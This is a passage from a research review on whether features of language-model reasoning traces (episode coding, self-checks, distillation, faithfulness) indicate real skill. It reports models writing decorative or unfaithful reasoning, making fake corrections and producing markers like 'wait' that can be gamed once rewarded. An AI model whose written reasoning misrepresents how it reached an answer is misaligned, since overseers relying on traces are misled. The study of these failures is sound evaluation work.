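Other researchers found that Qwen models could improve even when the rewards contained no information. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

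Cai and colleagues describe a wider debate about whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning or mainly brings out what a model acquired earlier. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so Qwen's gains from them suggest that it already had at least some of the ability. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' account, in which the habits come before the gains. Qwen could also have improved because it had seen the problems before.

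There is good evidence of this for MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards prompt Qwen to retrieve stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a test on newly generated calculations, which no model could have memorised. In that test, Qwen improved steadily only with correct rewards, and training with random rewards was unstable.

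Memorised problems probably don't explain all of the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* also describes studies that found such gains in models outside the Qwen family, or that attribute them to how the training method limits each update. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to how a question is laid out, so part of an apparent gain can come from a starting score that was too low. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo2 trained on the same text with the same random rewards got different results. How readily a model learns must therefore depend partly on something in the model that the training text doesn't show.

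These findings weaken the Countdown result less than they weaken results on published mathematics problems. Gandhi and colleagues generated their puzzles at random, rewarded only correct answers and a proper layout, and produced the effect in Llama as well. But anyone testing whether a marker forecasts gains from training needs fresh problems, because otherwise the marker may only identify models that were already trained on the answers.

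### How good a forecast this is

This case comes closest so far to showing that a process marker can change before scores do. The habits were present when both models scored low and their scores gave no reason to favour either. The evidence that the habits help cause later gains is also strong. Whether they can reliably forecast gains is less certain, because showing that would take many models and Gandhi and colleagues trained two. They did not train Llama-3.1-70B, which would have tested the forecast further. If the habits are what matters, that model should gain less from training than a Qwen model one-twentieth its size.

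The forecast is also narrower than the one evaluators usually want, because it covers only how much a given model will gain from a particular kind of training on a particular kind of problem. Without that training, Qwen would still have scored poorly despite its good habits. To predict how well a developer's next model will perform, an evaluator would also need to know how the developer planned to train it.

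It is also unclear whether the habits add anything to a more careful measurement of results. Two models with the same low score on single attempts may differ in how many puzzles they solve at least once in 64 attempts. Qin and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, their model without backtracking could solve most of the puzzles it had previously solved at least once in 64 attempts, usually on the first try. An evaluator could count those puzzles before training without reading any of the model's reasoning. To test whether the habits improve the forecast beyond that count, someone would have to give a few dozen models the same training.

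## Applying human think-aloud coding schemes to model reasoning

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in a number game, but researchers who study people have fuller schemes for coding what someone says while solving a problem. Language models can now apply these schemes to more text than any team of people could read. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme that Alan Schoenfeld developed for mathematics in the 1980s. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 elements of reasoning and compares models with people on the same problems.

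### Schoenfeld's episodes

Schoenfeld analysed hundreds of hours of recordings of people thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar mathematics problems. He divided each session into episodes, stretches of work that serve one function. His original scheme had six kinds of episode, and researchers later added monitoring as a seventh. Li, Fan and colleagues added an eighth, for stating the answer. The table illustrates each kind with the simple problem of counting the three-digit numbers whose digits add up to 5.

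| Episode | What the solver does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Restates the problem | "We want three-digit numbers whose digits add up to 5." |
| Analyse | Works out what must be true | "The first digit can't be zero, so it is between 1 and 5." |
| Plan | Announces the next step | "Next, count the possibilities for each first digit." |
| Implement | Carries out the step | "If it is 1, the others add up to 4, which gives five numbers." |
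| Explore | Tries out an idea without commitment | "Maybe there is a formula for this." |
| Verify | Checks a result | "Let me double-check: 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 is 15." |
| Monitor | Pauses to take stock | "Wait." |
| Answer | States the answer | "So the answer is 15." |

Schoenfeld watched students and mathematicians, and concluded that superior knowledge alone did not explain the mathematicians' success. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* that his theory separates what solvers know from how they use it, and attributes expert performance mainly to planning, monitoring and evaluation. In the digit problem, a poor solver might spend 20 minutes looking for a formula. A solver with better control would soon notice that the search wasn't working and start counting, even if they knew no more mathematics. Vessey's expert programmers showed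 similar control by giving up wrong explanations more readily than novices did.

In this theory, the mark of skill is making the right decision at the right moment. Counting how often someone explores or checks only partly measures this.

### How well a language model applies the labels

Li, Zhang and colleagues first tried the scheme on a single model, DeepSeek-R1. Trained annotators labelled 3,087 sentences from its solutions to 38 questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. GPT-4.1 then labelled the same sentences, matching the human labels 59.5% of the time with a simple prompt and 67.6% with the annotators' guidebook. With added examples, it matched 68.1% of the labels in the whole set but 80.5% in a portion kept for testing, so a single agreement figure may be misleading.

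They also found that planning tended to lead to implementing, and exploring to analysing, which they saw as strongly aligned with human behaviour. But they labelled only DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so they had no human sessions to compare these sequences with.

Li, Fan and colleagues applied the scheme on a much larger scale, with a method they call ThinkARM. They collected solutions by 15 models to 100 olympiad-level problems, totalling 410,991 sentences. People labelled 7,067 sentences from nine of the problems, and the researchers tested four language models against these labels. GPT-5 came closest, with 86% agreement, so they used it to label the full collection.

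If GPT-5 had assigned labels at random, using each as often as it actually did, it would still have matched people on about 20% of sentences. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance a labeller achieves. Here it is (0.863 − 0.203)/(1 − 0.203), or 0.83, which is high.

However, the published counts show that GPT-5 recognised 91% of the exploring sentences but only 73% of the analysing ones and 72% of the monitoring ones. It most often mislabelled analysing sentences as implementing, and monitoring sentences as verifying. If its errors were independent, it would recognise only about two-thirds of the moves from exploring to monitoring, which matter a good deal in the analysis of correct answers.

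Links between steps are harder for a language model to label than the steps themselves. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses eight kinds of step and 14 kinds of link, such as a link from a plan to the step that carries it out. Pairs of human annotators separately labeled 31 traces and agreed closely on both steps and links (0.89 and 0.92 on a scale like kappa's). The best language models scored 0.87 out of 1 at reproducing the human labels for steps, but 0.65 for links. This matters for judging decomposition, because a reader has to know whether the solver named the parts and whether it later combined them.

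### The same model in two modes

The mix of labels differs greatly between models that reason at length before answering and models that answer directly. Qwen3-32B can do either. On the olympiad problems, 11.6% of its text was labeled exploring and 10.5% verifying when it reasoned at length, compared with 1.0% and 3.4% when it answered directly. Nearly two-thirds of the text in its direct answers was labeled implementing.

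The share of its text that a model spends on checking depends partly on the problem. When Li, Fan and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode on 50 grade-school problems, 55.9% of its text was verification. The model spent a far larger share of its text on checking when the problems required less of it. If an evaluator compared how much two models checked their work on different tasks, any difference would mostly reflect the tasks.

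An evaluator also needs access to the reasoning. For o1-mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Li, Fan and colleagues could see only the final response, and exploring made up less than 1% of it. The episodes in these responses looked much like those of models that don't reason at length. The episode profile also doesn't show how capable a model is, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had nearly the same profile as DeepSeek-R1.

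### Predicting correct answers from episodes

To find out which episodes go with correct answers, Li, Fan and colleagues took 500 traces from five reasoning models. They described each trace by about 75 numbers: its length, the share of text in each kind of episode, and how often each kind followed each other kind. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the chance of a correct answer as

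P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is one of the numbers describing the trace, measured in standard deviations from the average, and each w is a weight that the fitting procedure chooses. The researchers also penalised the total size of the weights, which sets many weak ones to exactly zero. Fifty features kept a weight. These were among the largest:

| Feature of the trace | Weight |
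|---|---|
| Moves from exploring to monitoring | +0.41 |
| Moves from exploring to analysing | +0.31 |
| Total length | −0.36 |
| Moves from exploring straight to the answer | −0.41 |
| Moves from exploring to verifying | −0.45 |
| Share of text spent exploring | −0.54 |

For a trace with a 50% chance of being correct, one standard deviation more moves from exploring to monitoring would raise the predicted chance to 60% if everything else stayed the same. One standard deviation more exploring would lower it to 37%. Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that exploration is a branching point, where successful solvers stop to assess their progress or go back to analysing, while unsuccessful ones carry on or answer too soon.

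This sounds like Schoenfeld's account of mathematicians, but the labels are narrower than his ideas. In the guidebook, "monitor" covers only short interjections without content, such as "Hmm" or "Wait", and "explore" covers only tentative sentences such as "Maybe we can try…". The trial calculation that follows is labelled as implementing. A trace therefore scores higher if a guess is followed by "Wait" (a weight of +0.41) and lower if it is followed by an explicit check (−0.45). Li, Fan and colleagues suggest that such checks come too early, before the solver has formed a proper hypothesis. They may be right, but the contrast depends on telling monitoring from verifying, and GPT-5 labelled 12% of the monitoring sentences as verifying.

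Differences in problem difficulty could also produce these weights, since a hard problem probably makes all five models explore more, write more and fail more often. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem would separate the two explanations.

Li, Fan and colleagues do not report testing how accurately the regression predicts the results of traces it was not fitted to. They call the analysis a diagnostic case study. With 50 features and only 500 traces, some of the weights may reflect chance, so the regression is more useful for generating hypotheses than for predicting success.

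Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, did test their labels on unseen traces, though their purpose was to tell models apart. They had a language model compare pairs of traces, describe how they differed, and turn the descriptions into labels. A simple classifier could then use the labels to identify which of two models had written a new trace. Its accuracy was 80 to 93% when the two were the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. The labels outperformed Gandhi and colleagues' four habits by 11.7% on average in comparisons of Qwen3 models of different sizes.

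Some of the differences the researchers found do not clearly fit a coding scheme designed for people. Smaller models repeated information and kept returning to the same reasoning, whereas the largest model kept track of its argument and checked that its method suited the problem. When the researchers steered smaller models towards the largest model's style, their accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose by 3.3 to 5.7%. A fixed human scheme may leave out some of the best signs of skill in a model.

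### Twenty-eight elements in people and models

Li, Kargupta and colleagues drew their 28 elements from many branches of cognitive science. Some are properties of sound reasoning, such as logical coherence. Others concern how solvers control their own thinking or organise what they know. The rest are operations such as verification, backtracking and problem decomposition (listed as "decomposition and integration"). GPT-4.1 scored every element in each trace as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2).

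The collection contains about 192,000 traces from 18 models, although one of the 18 is actually a set of edited traces for problems with images. To compare models with people, the researchers wrote 30 problems that require no special knowledge: ten mathematical story problems, ten that asked the solver to diagnose a difficulty (such as a friend taking two days to answer messages) and propose a remedy, and ten complicated cases without a single right answer. They recruited people on Prolific to think aloud while solving the problems, and obtained 1,346 usable transcripts from 236 participants. Fifteen models each attempted every problem once.

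The next table gives average scores for some of the elements. The researchers adjusted the scores for length because longer traces contain more of everything.

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition and integration | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.62 | 1.13 |
| Selective attention (picking out relevant details) | 1.29 | 0.78 | 1.64 | 1.05 |
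| Forward chaining (reasoning from known facts) | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | about 1.8 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Decomposition was associated with success in both humans and models, but failed model traces scored exactly as high on it as successful human ones. Part of the difference between humans and models may come from how the researchers collected the traces, because people thinking aloud leave familiar steps unsaid, as Li, Kargupta and colleagues point out. Whatever the cause, a decomposition standard based on successful human transcripts would be too lenient for models.

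The participants were not experts. Only 38% of their attempts were correct, while the models got about 80% right, judging from the averages. The human scores therefore describe better and worse attempts by ordinary people. Experts might show a different pattern, as medical specialists did when they explained less than students.

The mix of problems may account for some of the gaps between correct and incorrect traces. In models, the average verification score was 0.76 lower on the complicated cases than on the story problems. If models also failed more often on the complicated cases, that alone could produce the whole 0.58 gap in verification between their correct and incorrect traces. This explanation is weaker for decomposition in people, whose score was only 0.08 lower on the complicated cases, far less than the 0.44 gap between their correct and incorrect attempts.

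GPT-4.1 also judged whether answers were correct by comparing each with a reference answer. If it favoured clear, well-organised reasoning, it might have scored that reasoning higher for coherence and also been more likely to mark the answer correct. Some of the link between the elements and correctness could then reflect this bias.

Metacognitive controls, the ways people direct and assess their own reasoning, made up 25% of the total element score in incorrect human attempts and 17% in correct ones, although a simple reading of Schoenfeld would suggest that they accompany success. Most of the increase was in self-awareness, which included remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems." In models, self-awareness was more common in correct traces. A person who admits to being lost is thinking about their own thinking, but is not showing the control that Schoenfeld described, such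 as deciding to change course.

### Failed traces that still read well

Logical coherence was 77% higher in correct human transcripts than in incorrect ones. It differed less than half as much between story problems and complicated cases, so the mix of problems can't fully explain the gap. People who went wrong tended to sound confused. Coherence in correct and incorrect model traces differed by only 0.18 points, less than a quarter of the human difference. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that language models may produce locally consistent text by default, even when the reasoning behind it has failed. Someone used to judging people might take a model's fluent, orderly trace as a sign of understanding when it carries almost no information about success.

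Marking a trace down for each mistake doesn't solve this problem, because most mistakes don't affect the result. For mathematics and science problems, Lee and colleagues traced which earlier steps each conclusion relied on. In reasoning models, 79.6% of wrong steps played no part in the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still correct, and the remaining 14.4% led to a wrong answer.

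The models' comments on their own steps were more informative. When a model commented favourably on a step, the step was correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% when the comment expressed uncertainty and 45.6% when it was negative. Explicit corrections partway through a solution also helped on average. Among the statements that models revised, the share that were right rose from 64% before the correction to 84% after it.

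Lee and colleagues also compared the written links between steps with a measure of how much earlier steps influenced later ones. The measure is how much the probabilities of the words in a later step change when an earlier step is hidden from the model. In traces by the model QwQ-32B on competition mathematics, it predicted the written links hardly better than guessing that each step depends on the ones just before it. A model may write that a conclusion follows from a check made 20 steps earlier when that check had little influence on the conclusion.

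### Where successful traces begin

Li, Kargupta and colleagues also studied the order of the elements. For each kind of problem, they built two chains of up to seven elements. One used the most common starting point and next steps, and the other used the starting point and next steps most strongly associated with correct answers. These chains are composites, so there may be no single trace that followed one from start to finish.

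On problems with a fixed procedure and on diagnosis problems, the successful chain began with selective attention, in which the solver picked out the relevant features before starting to build an answer. The typical chain began with forward chaining, which was the first element in 36% of traces on procedural problems and 45% on diagnosis problems. This difference resembles the one Chi and colleagues found between expert physicists, who saw the principle behind a problem, and novices, who saw ramps and pendulums.

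Looking before calculating is a better sign of skill when the solver has to decide which details matter. On the story problems that both people and models attempted, the successful chains of both groups began with forward chaining. A story problem about speed and distance usually contains little irrelevant detail, so a solver loses nothing by calculating right away.

Whether backtracking was associated with success also depended on the problem, as it had in Countdown and Arc 1D. On the problems that people also attempted, backtracking was more common in the models' correct traces than in their incorrect ones, but on procedural problems in the large collection, it was associated with failure.

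### Turning the pattern into instructions

If successful patterns help cause success, giving them to a model as instructions should improve its answers. Li, Kargupta and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the successful chain for each of 11 kinds of problem into written guidance. For a dilemma, a model would identify the values in conflict, list possible resolutions, and then work out what follows from each. They tested 15 models on 50 problems of each kind, with and without the guidance. For each model, they chose equal numbers of problems that it had originally got right and wrong.

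| Group of five models | Change in accuracy, all problems | Open-ended problems only |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | +5.3 points | +9.7 points |
| Middle | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Weakest | −3.6 | +0.8 |

When instructed to follow the successful order of steps, the strongest models improved from 59.0% to 64.3%, which suggests that they could already carry out the steps but often didn't use them unprompted. Weaker models lost accuracy, and Li, Kargupta and colleagues think this was because following a plan with several phases while solving the problem was too much for them.

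The largest gain, 18.8 points, came when the strongest models answered dilemmas, but it is the hardest to interpret. A dilemma has no correct answer, so GPT-4.1 compared each response with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the guidance. Models that followed the guidance may have given answers that were more like Claude's but no better. This objection doesn't apply to well-structured problems, which have definite answers, and the strongest models still gained 5.9 points on those.

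The study compared guidance with no guidance, so any set of careful instructions might have produced some of the improvement. Researchers could test whether the order of steps matters by giving the same models equally long guidance based on the typical chain.

### From the same attempt to later ability

Both large studies relate the steps in an attempt to the result of that same attempt. Neither follows models as they improve or tests whether a model that decomposes problems well but fails today will do better after more training. The guidance experiment comes closest to such a test, because it revealed ability that ordinary scores had missed. But the models that gained were the ones that already scored highest, so the existing scores predicted well which models would benefit.

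Li, Kargupta and colleagues propose applying their scheme to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. This would show when each element appears and which stage of training produces it. It could also test whether decomposition is a leading indicator, which remains untested.

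## Models that copy the form of good reasoning

A model can acquire the look of skilled reasoning through distillation, in which developers train it to reproduce the outputs of a larger model. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1, which has 671 billion parameters, into models with between 1.5 and 70 billion. These smaller models might learn to imitate how R1 talks about a problem without learning to solve it as well as R1 does.

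### Similar profiles, different ability

The table shows how three models divided their text among Schoenfeld's episodes on the 100 olympiad-level problems that Li, Fan and colleagues labelled. Figures are percentages, and differences are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Episode | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5-billion copy | Difference from R1 | GPT-4o | Difference from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
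| Read | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| Analyse | 30.8 | 26.9 | 3.8 | 22.7 | 8.1 |
| Plan | 5.7 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 13.0 | 7.3 |
| Implement | 36.4 | 34.4 | 2.0 | 40.8 | 4.4 |
| Explore | 9.2 | 13.2 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Verify | 10.2 | 11.4 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Answer | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Monitor | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Half the total | | | 7.2 | | 20.8 |

The total counts each mismatch twice, because text missing from one category turns up in another. Half the total is therefore the share of one model's text that would need a different label for the two profiles to match. By this measure, the small copy is much closer to R1 than GPT-4o is. Some of GPT-4o's distance is because Li, Fan and colleagues had only its visible answers to label, but had R1's reasoning as well as its answers.

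The copy is much less capable than R1. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested both on six kinds of reasoning problem that ordinary people can mostly solve. R1 got 97.2% right on average and the copy 77.7%. The gap was widest on everyday judgments about cause and effect, where R1 got 88.9% and the copy 47.2%.

Two other models show the same mismatch. By the same calculation, the profiles of R1's seven-billion-parameter copy and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, differ by only 3.8 points. Yet QwQ-32B solved 68.5% of the problems on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, while the copy solved 39.4% (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Verification Dilemma*).

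One possible warning sign in the smallest copy's profile is that it explores more than R1, since Li, Fan and colleagues associated exploring with wrong answers. But QwQ-32B explores even more, at 14.0% of its text, so an evaluator who relied on this sign would have ranked QwQ-32B below the copy.

### What a copy gains and loses

People take longer over harder problems, and R1 writes more on the problems that take people longer. Hu and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.64 between the length of R1's reasoning and human response times. For six smaller models distilled from R1, the average was 0.34. Their size can't explain all of this drop, because ordinary versions of the same models that weren't trained on R1's examples averaged 0.53.

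Hu and colleagues blame the way distillation works. A model learning by imitation gives the same weight to every word, whether it belongs to a decisive step or to filler. R1 learned by reinforcement, which strengthened long reasoning only when it led to correct answers. This explanation is plausible, but they did not train a small model by reinforcement for comparison.

Their results also show that the copies learned more than a style. The six copies averaged 90.0% correct, compared with 85.7% for their ordinary counterparts. The smallest copy scored about eight points higher than its counterpart, which scored 69.3%.

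Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, also found that the copies differed from ordinary models in more than wording. The copies often began sentences with "Wait", "Hmm" or "Okay", while ordinary models more often used "First" or "Determine". On Countdown puzzles, the copies also assigned lower probabilities to their own sentences as the puzzles became harder, which suggests that their uncertainty rose with difficulty. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, these probabilities increased as the puzzles became harder, perhaps because the copies spent more of their text restating the clues.

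### Checks that rarely change anything

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer after reaching it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined these checks in R1 and QwQ on competition mathematics. R1's checks corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections were to the answer's format. QwQ's checks corrected nothing and made three right answers wrong. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little that could have exposed a mistake.

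Long and colleagues had GPT-5 mark each step throughout an attempt in which one of four models evaluated or revised its own reasoning. These reflection steps often made up a third or more of the total. In all four models, their share was highest on MATH-500, even though its problems are easier than those of the AIME. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) also found more reflection on easier problems, and most of it reaffirmed the model's first answer.

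In Qwen3-8B, between 40 and 58% of the reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, and 85 to 95% of those rechecks confirmed it. The rechecks can still be useful. If one in ten finds an error, an attempt with ten rechecks will contain one correction on average, which can be enough to make the final answer right.

Long and colleagues tested whether models could do without rechecks. Whenever a model began one, they inserted a sentence telling it to move on. This lowered the three models' average accuracy on five tests by 1.4 to 2.5 points. They then suppressed only the rechecks that resembled earlier ones that had rarely found errors. Two models gained about half a point and the third lost 0.9, while all three wrote 8 or 9% less. Some rechecks are therefore useful, but the total number of rechecks is a poor guide to how many of them are.

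The evidence on sudden changes of approach is similar. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, analysed more than a million traces and found that such changes were rare, did not become more common with training and seldom improved accuracy. But deliberately triggering a change at moments of high uncertainty reliably raised accuracy.

### Training on damaged reasoning

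If training on good reasoning helps a model because it learns the argument, training on broken arguments should not help. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained it on 4,618 worked solutions by another reasoning model, then repeated the training from the start with damaged solutions. The table gives its average score on four mathematics tests after each training run.

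| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Two-thirds of steps deleted | 53.5 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

Even a lot of false arithmetic did little harm to the model's performance, much as Llama had benefited from Countdown examples with wrong answers. Breaking the connection between steps hurt performance far more.

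Words such as "wait" were neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. The model did nearly as well when its training examples lacked them. After training on solutions with two-thirds of the steps missing, it used them 45 times as often as it had before training and wrote nine times as much, but scored no better. After training on shuffled steps, it began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although it had not yet written anything to reconsider.

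In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm had explored it, and a correct path. For some models, they swapped the records so that each maze came with the record from a different maze. The algorithm follows exact rules, so a program could verify every search the trained models wrote.

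A model with no search records solved 10.0% of new mazes, one with the right records solved 79.9%, and one with swapped records solved 83.3%. When the model with the right records found a path, the search it wrote was valid 97.7% of the time. The model with swapped records never wrote a valid search. An evaluator who graded the written searches would have given the model with the right records nearly full marks and the one with swapped records none, though the latter solved slightly more mazes.

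Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers while making its steps worse. One model had learned from correct records of another type of maze. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 40.8% to 63.7%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid search fell from 89.0% to 52.1%. In the first model, validity stayed at about 98%.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes similar evidence from a question-answering experiment, in which models learned better from wrong steps followed by right answers than from correct steps. The traces that users found easiest to understand did not produce comparable accuracy.

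Other experiments limit how far these results generalise. When Cai and colleagues swapped the reasoning between Countdown puzzles, training almost completely failed. The Qwen model trained on steps from other solutions did worse than with no training. The maze models may have coped because they saw 500,000 correct paths and could learn from them to solve mazes directly. Writing a long search, even an irrelevant one, would also have given them more computation before they committed to a path. But Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from an ordinary eight-billion-parameter language model, so training from scratch can't fully explain the maze results.

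Writing out steps can improve a model's answers even if the model doesn't use those steps the way a reader would understand them. Someone who reads a reasoning trace literally assumes that the written argument led to the answer, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which models relied on a hint placed in the question but never mentioned it. More recent experiments examine how faithfulness varies between tasks and between the steps of a single trace.

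In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a model's written reasoning with its internal activity. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the model's eventual answer from that activity, and applied it at successive points in the reasoning. At the same points, a second language model read the text and judged whether the first had reached a final answer.

On exam questions that mostly required recall, the probe could predict R1's answer well before the text revealed it. For one question about the term "New World Order", the probe predicted the answer with more than 90% confidence as soon as the question ended, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader of the text improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between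 these rates, which for R1 was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text was a less reliable guide than R1's, even on hard questions.

They also counted turns such as backtracking and sudden realisations. In traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, 2.0% of R1's steps contained a turn, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. Turns are thus a weak sign of real uncertainty, since they were only about twice as common in the uncertain traces. They also did not reliably occur near the moments when the probe's prediction changed.

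Zhao and colleagues measured how much each step affected the answer. They changed the numbers in a step slightly and recorded how the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered as well, and averaged the two effects:

score = ½ (|a − b| + |c − d|)

Here a and b are the probabilities with the original step and with the changed step when the earlier steps are intact, and c and d are the same probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. For example, if changing a step lowers the probability from 0.980 to 0.977 when the earlier steps are intact and from 0.400 to 0.395 when they are altered, the score is 0.004.

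Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative. Some of these decorative steps were self-checks. In one example, the researchers corrupted the steps before a correct self-check but left the check unchanged. The model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

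These problems are fairly easy for such models. Boppana and colleagues' results suggest that written reasoning matters more when a model could not answer without it, so traces from hard tasks should be better evidence of how a model works than traces from easy ones.

### When a marker earns a reward

Suppose a developer gives a model extra reward in training each time it checks its work. The easiest way to get that reward is to write "Let me double-check" and repeat the last calculation. The number of checks would rise, whether or not the model got better at finding its mistakes.

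The marker would then be useless to an evaluator. In the first section's example, where one agent in ten had the skill, an agent that showed a marker rare among unskilled agents had a 77% chance of being skilled. If training makes unskilled agents show the marker as often as skilled ones do, that chance falls to 10%, the same as if the evaluator had read nothing.

None of these experiments rewarded a marker directly. Gandhi and colleagues gave no credit for good reasoning, which is one reason the habits in their models could still be informative. But the 45-fold increase in words such as "wait" shows how easily models can learn to produce a marker through imitation alone. People also respond to incentives to produce markers, as Karvetski and colleagues' forecasters did when they wrote longer reasons without becoming more accurate.

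A marker can also stop indicating good reasoning without being rewarded in training. If a developer repeatedly keeps the version of a model that a judge rates highest, features the judge favors will become more common, including ones that don't reflect good reasoning. An evaluator who keeps using a marker should measure how often weak models show it in each new generation, because the earlier rate may no longer hold.

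### What distinguishes a real check

The form of good reasoning can still help a model. Distillation raised the copies' accuracy, and suppressing every recheck lowered scores. Chen and colleagues also showed that better reflection can fix a failed attempt. They took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut the text off after that answer, and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change its strategy. The models then corrected 43 of the answers. However, all 62 answers were wrong, and a model asked to find the cause of an error can infer that there is one. The same prompt might also lead models to abandon some right answers, which the experiment did not test. The checking that models do without such prompts may also be improving, since Chen and colleagues found more effective self-monitoring in a newer model, MiniMax-M2.

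A real check has to be able to fail. In the earlier example of counting three-digit numbers whose digits add up to 5, the solver wrote, "Let me double-check: 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 is 15." This could catch an error in the addition but not in the five numbers being added. A stronger check would count the three-digit numbers a different way. Taking 1 from the first digit leaves 4 to divide among the three digits, and there are (6 × 5)/2 = 15 ways to do that. If one of the five numbers had been wrong, the two totals would have differed.

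The second count is also better because it uses new information, in this case a separate line of reasoning. For an agent, the new information might be a program's output or the contents of a file it has not yet opened. Claiming to have consulted something is not enough. Chen and colleagues describe a failed attempt in which R1 relied on "references I found" for a formula and settled on a wrong answer.

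Finally, what the model does next must depend on the result. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, inserted messages into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to tell it that it had made an error. In its first solution, the model genuinely corrected the error 67.1% of the time, and 32.4% of the time it edited the text but kept the same faulty logic. In later solutions to the same problem, it made fake corrections of this kind 64.2% of the time and no correction 31.1% of the time.

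One of R1's successful attempts met all three conditions. The problem gave the area of a quadrilateral inside a triangle as 288, but R1 calculated that the whole triangle had an area of 81. R1 traced the contradiction to its coordinates, which came from code meant only for drawing the figure. It then discarded them and started again.

A reader can often see whether a check used new information. When a check passes, it is harder to tell whether the model would have acted on a failure, because the next step is the same whether the check was real or empty. Researchers who can edit a trace can insert an error and see what the model does. Evaluators who can only read the trace have to rely mainly on the checks that failed, which were at most 15% of the rechecks in Qwen3-8B.

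## Two readings of the same failed proofs at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Mathematical proofs are a good test of whether a model's reasoning is sound or only looks sound, because one invalid step can ruin an argument that otherwise reads well. In March 2025, leading language models attempted six new problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and nearly all their proofs failed. The researchers who organised the grading concluded that the models were far from reasoning rigorously. But Greg Burnham, who writes about AI and mathematics for the research group Epoch AI, thought the models were already close to solving several of the problems.

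### Grading the proofs

The olympiad, or USAMO, is one of the hardest contests for American high-school students. Each of its six problems asks for a full proof worth up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the problems to models within hours of their release, before any model could have trained on the solutions. Each model made four attempts at each problem. All four judges had been on their countries' olympiad teams or in the final stage of selection for them. Two judges graded each problem and gave partial credit for significant progress. They read the finished proofs without the reasoning traces and, for the first models, without knowing which model had written each proof.

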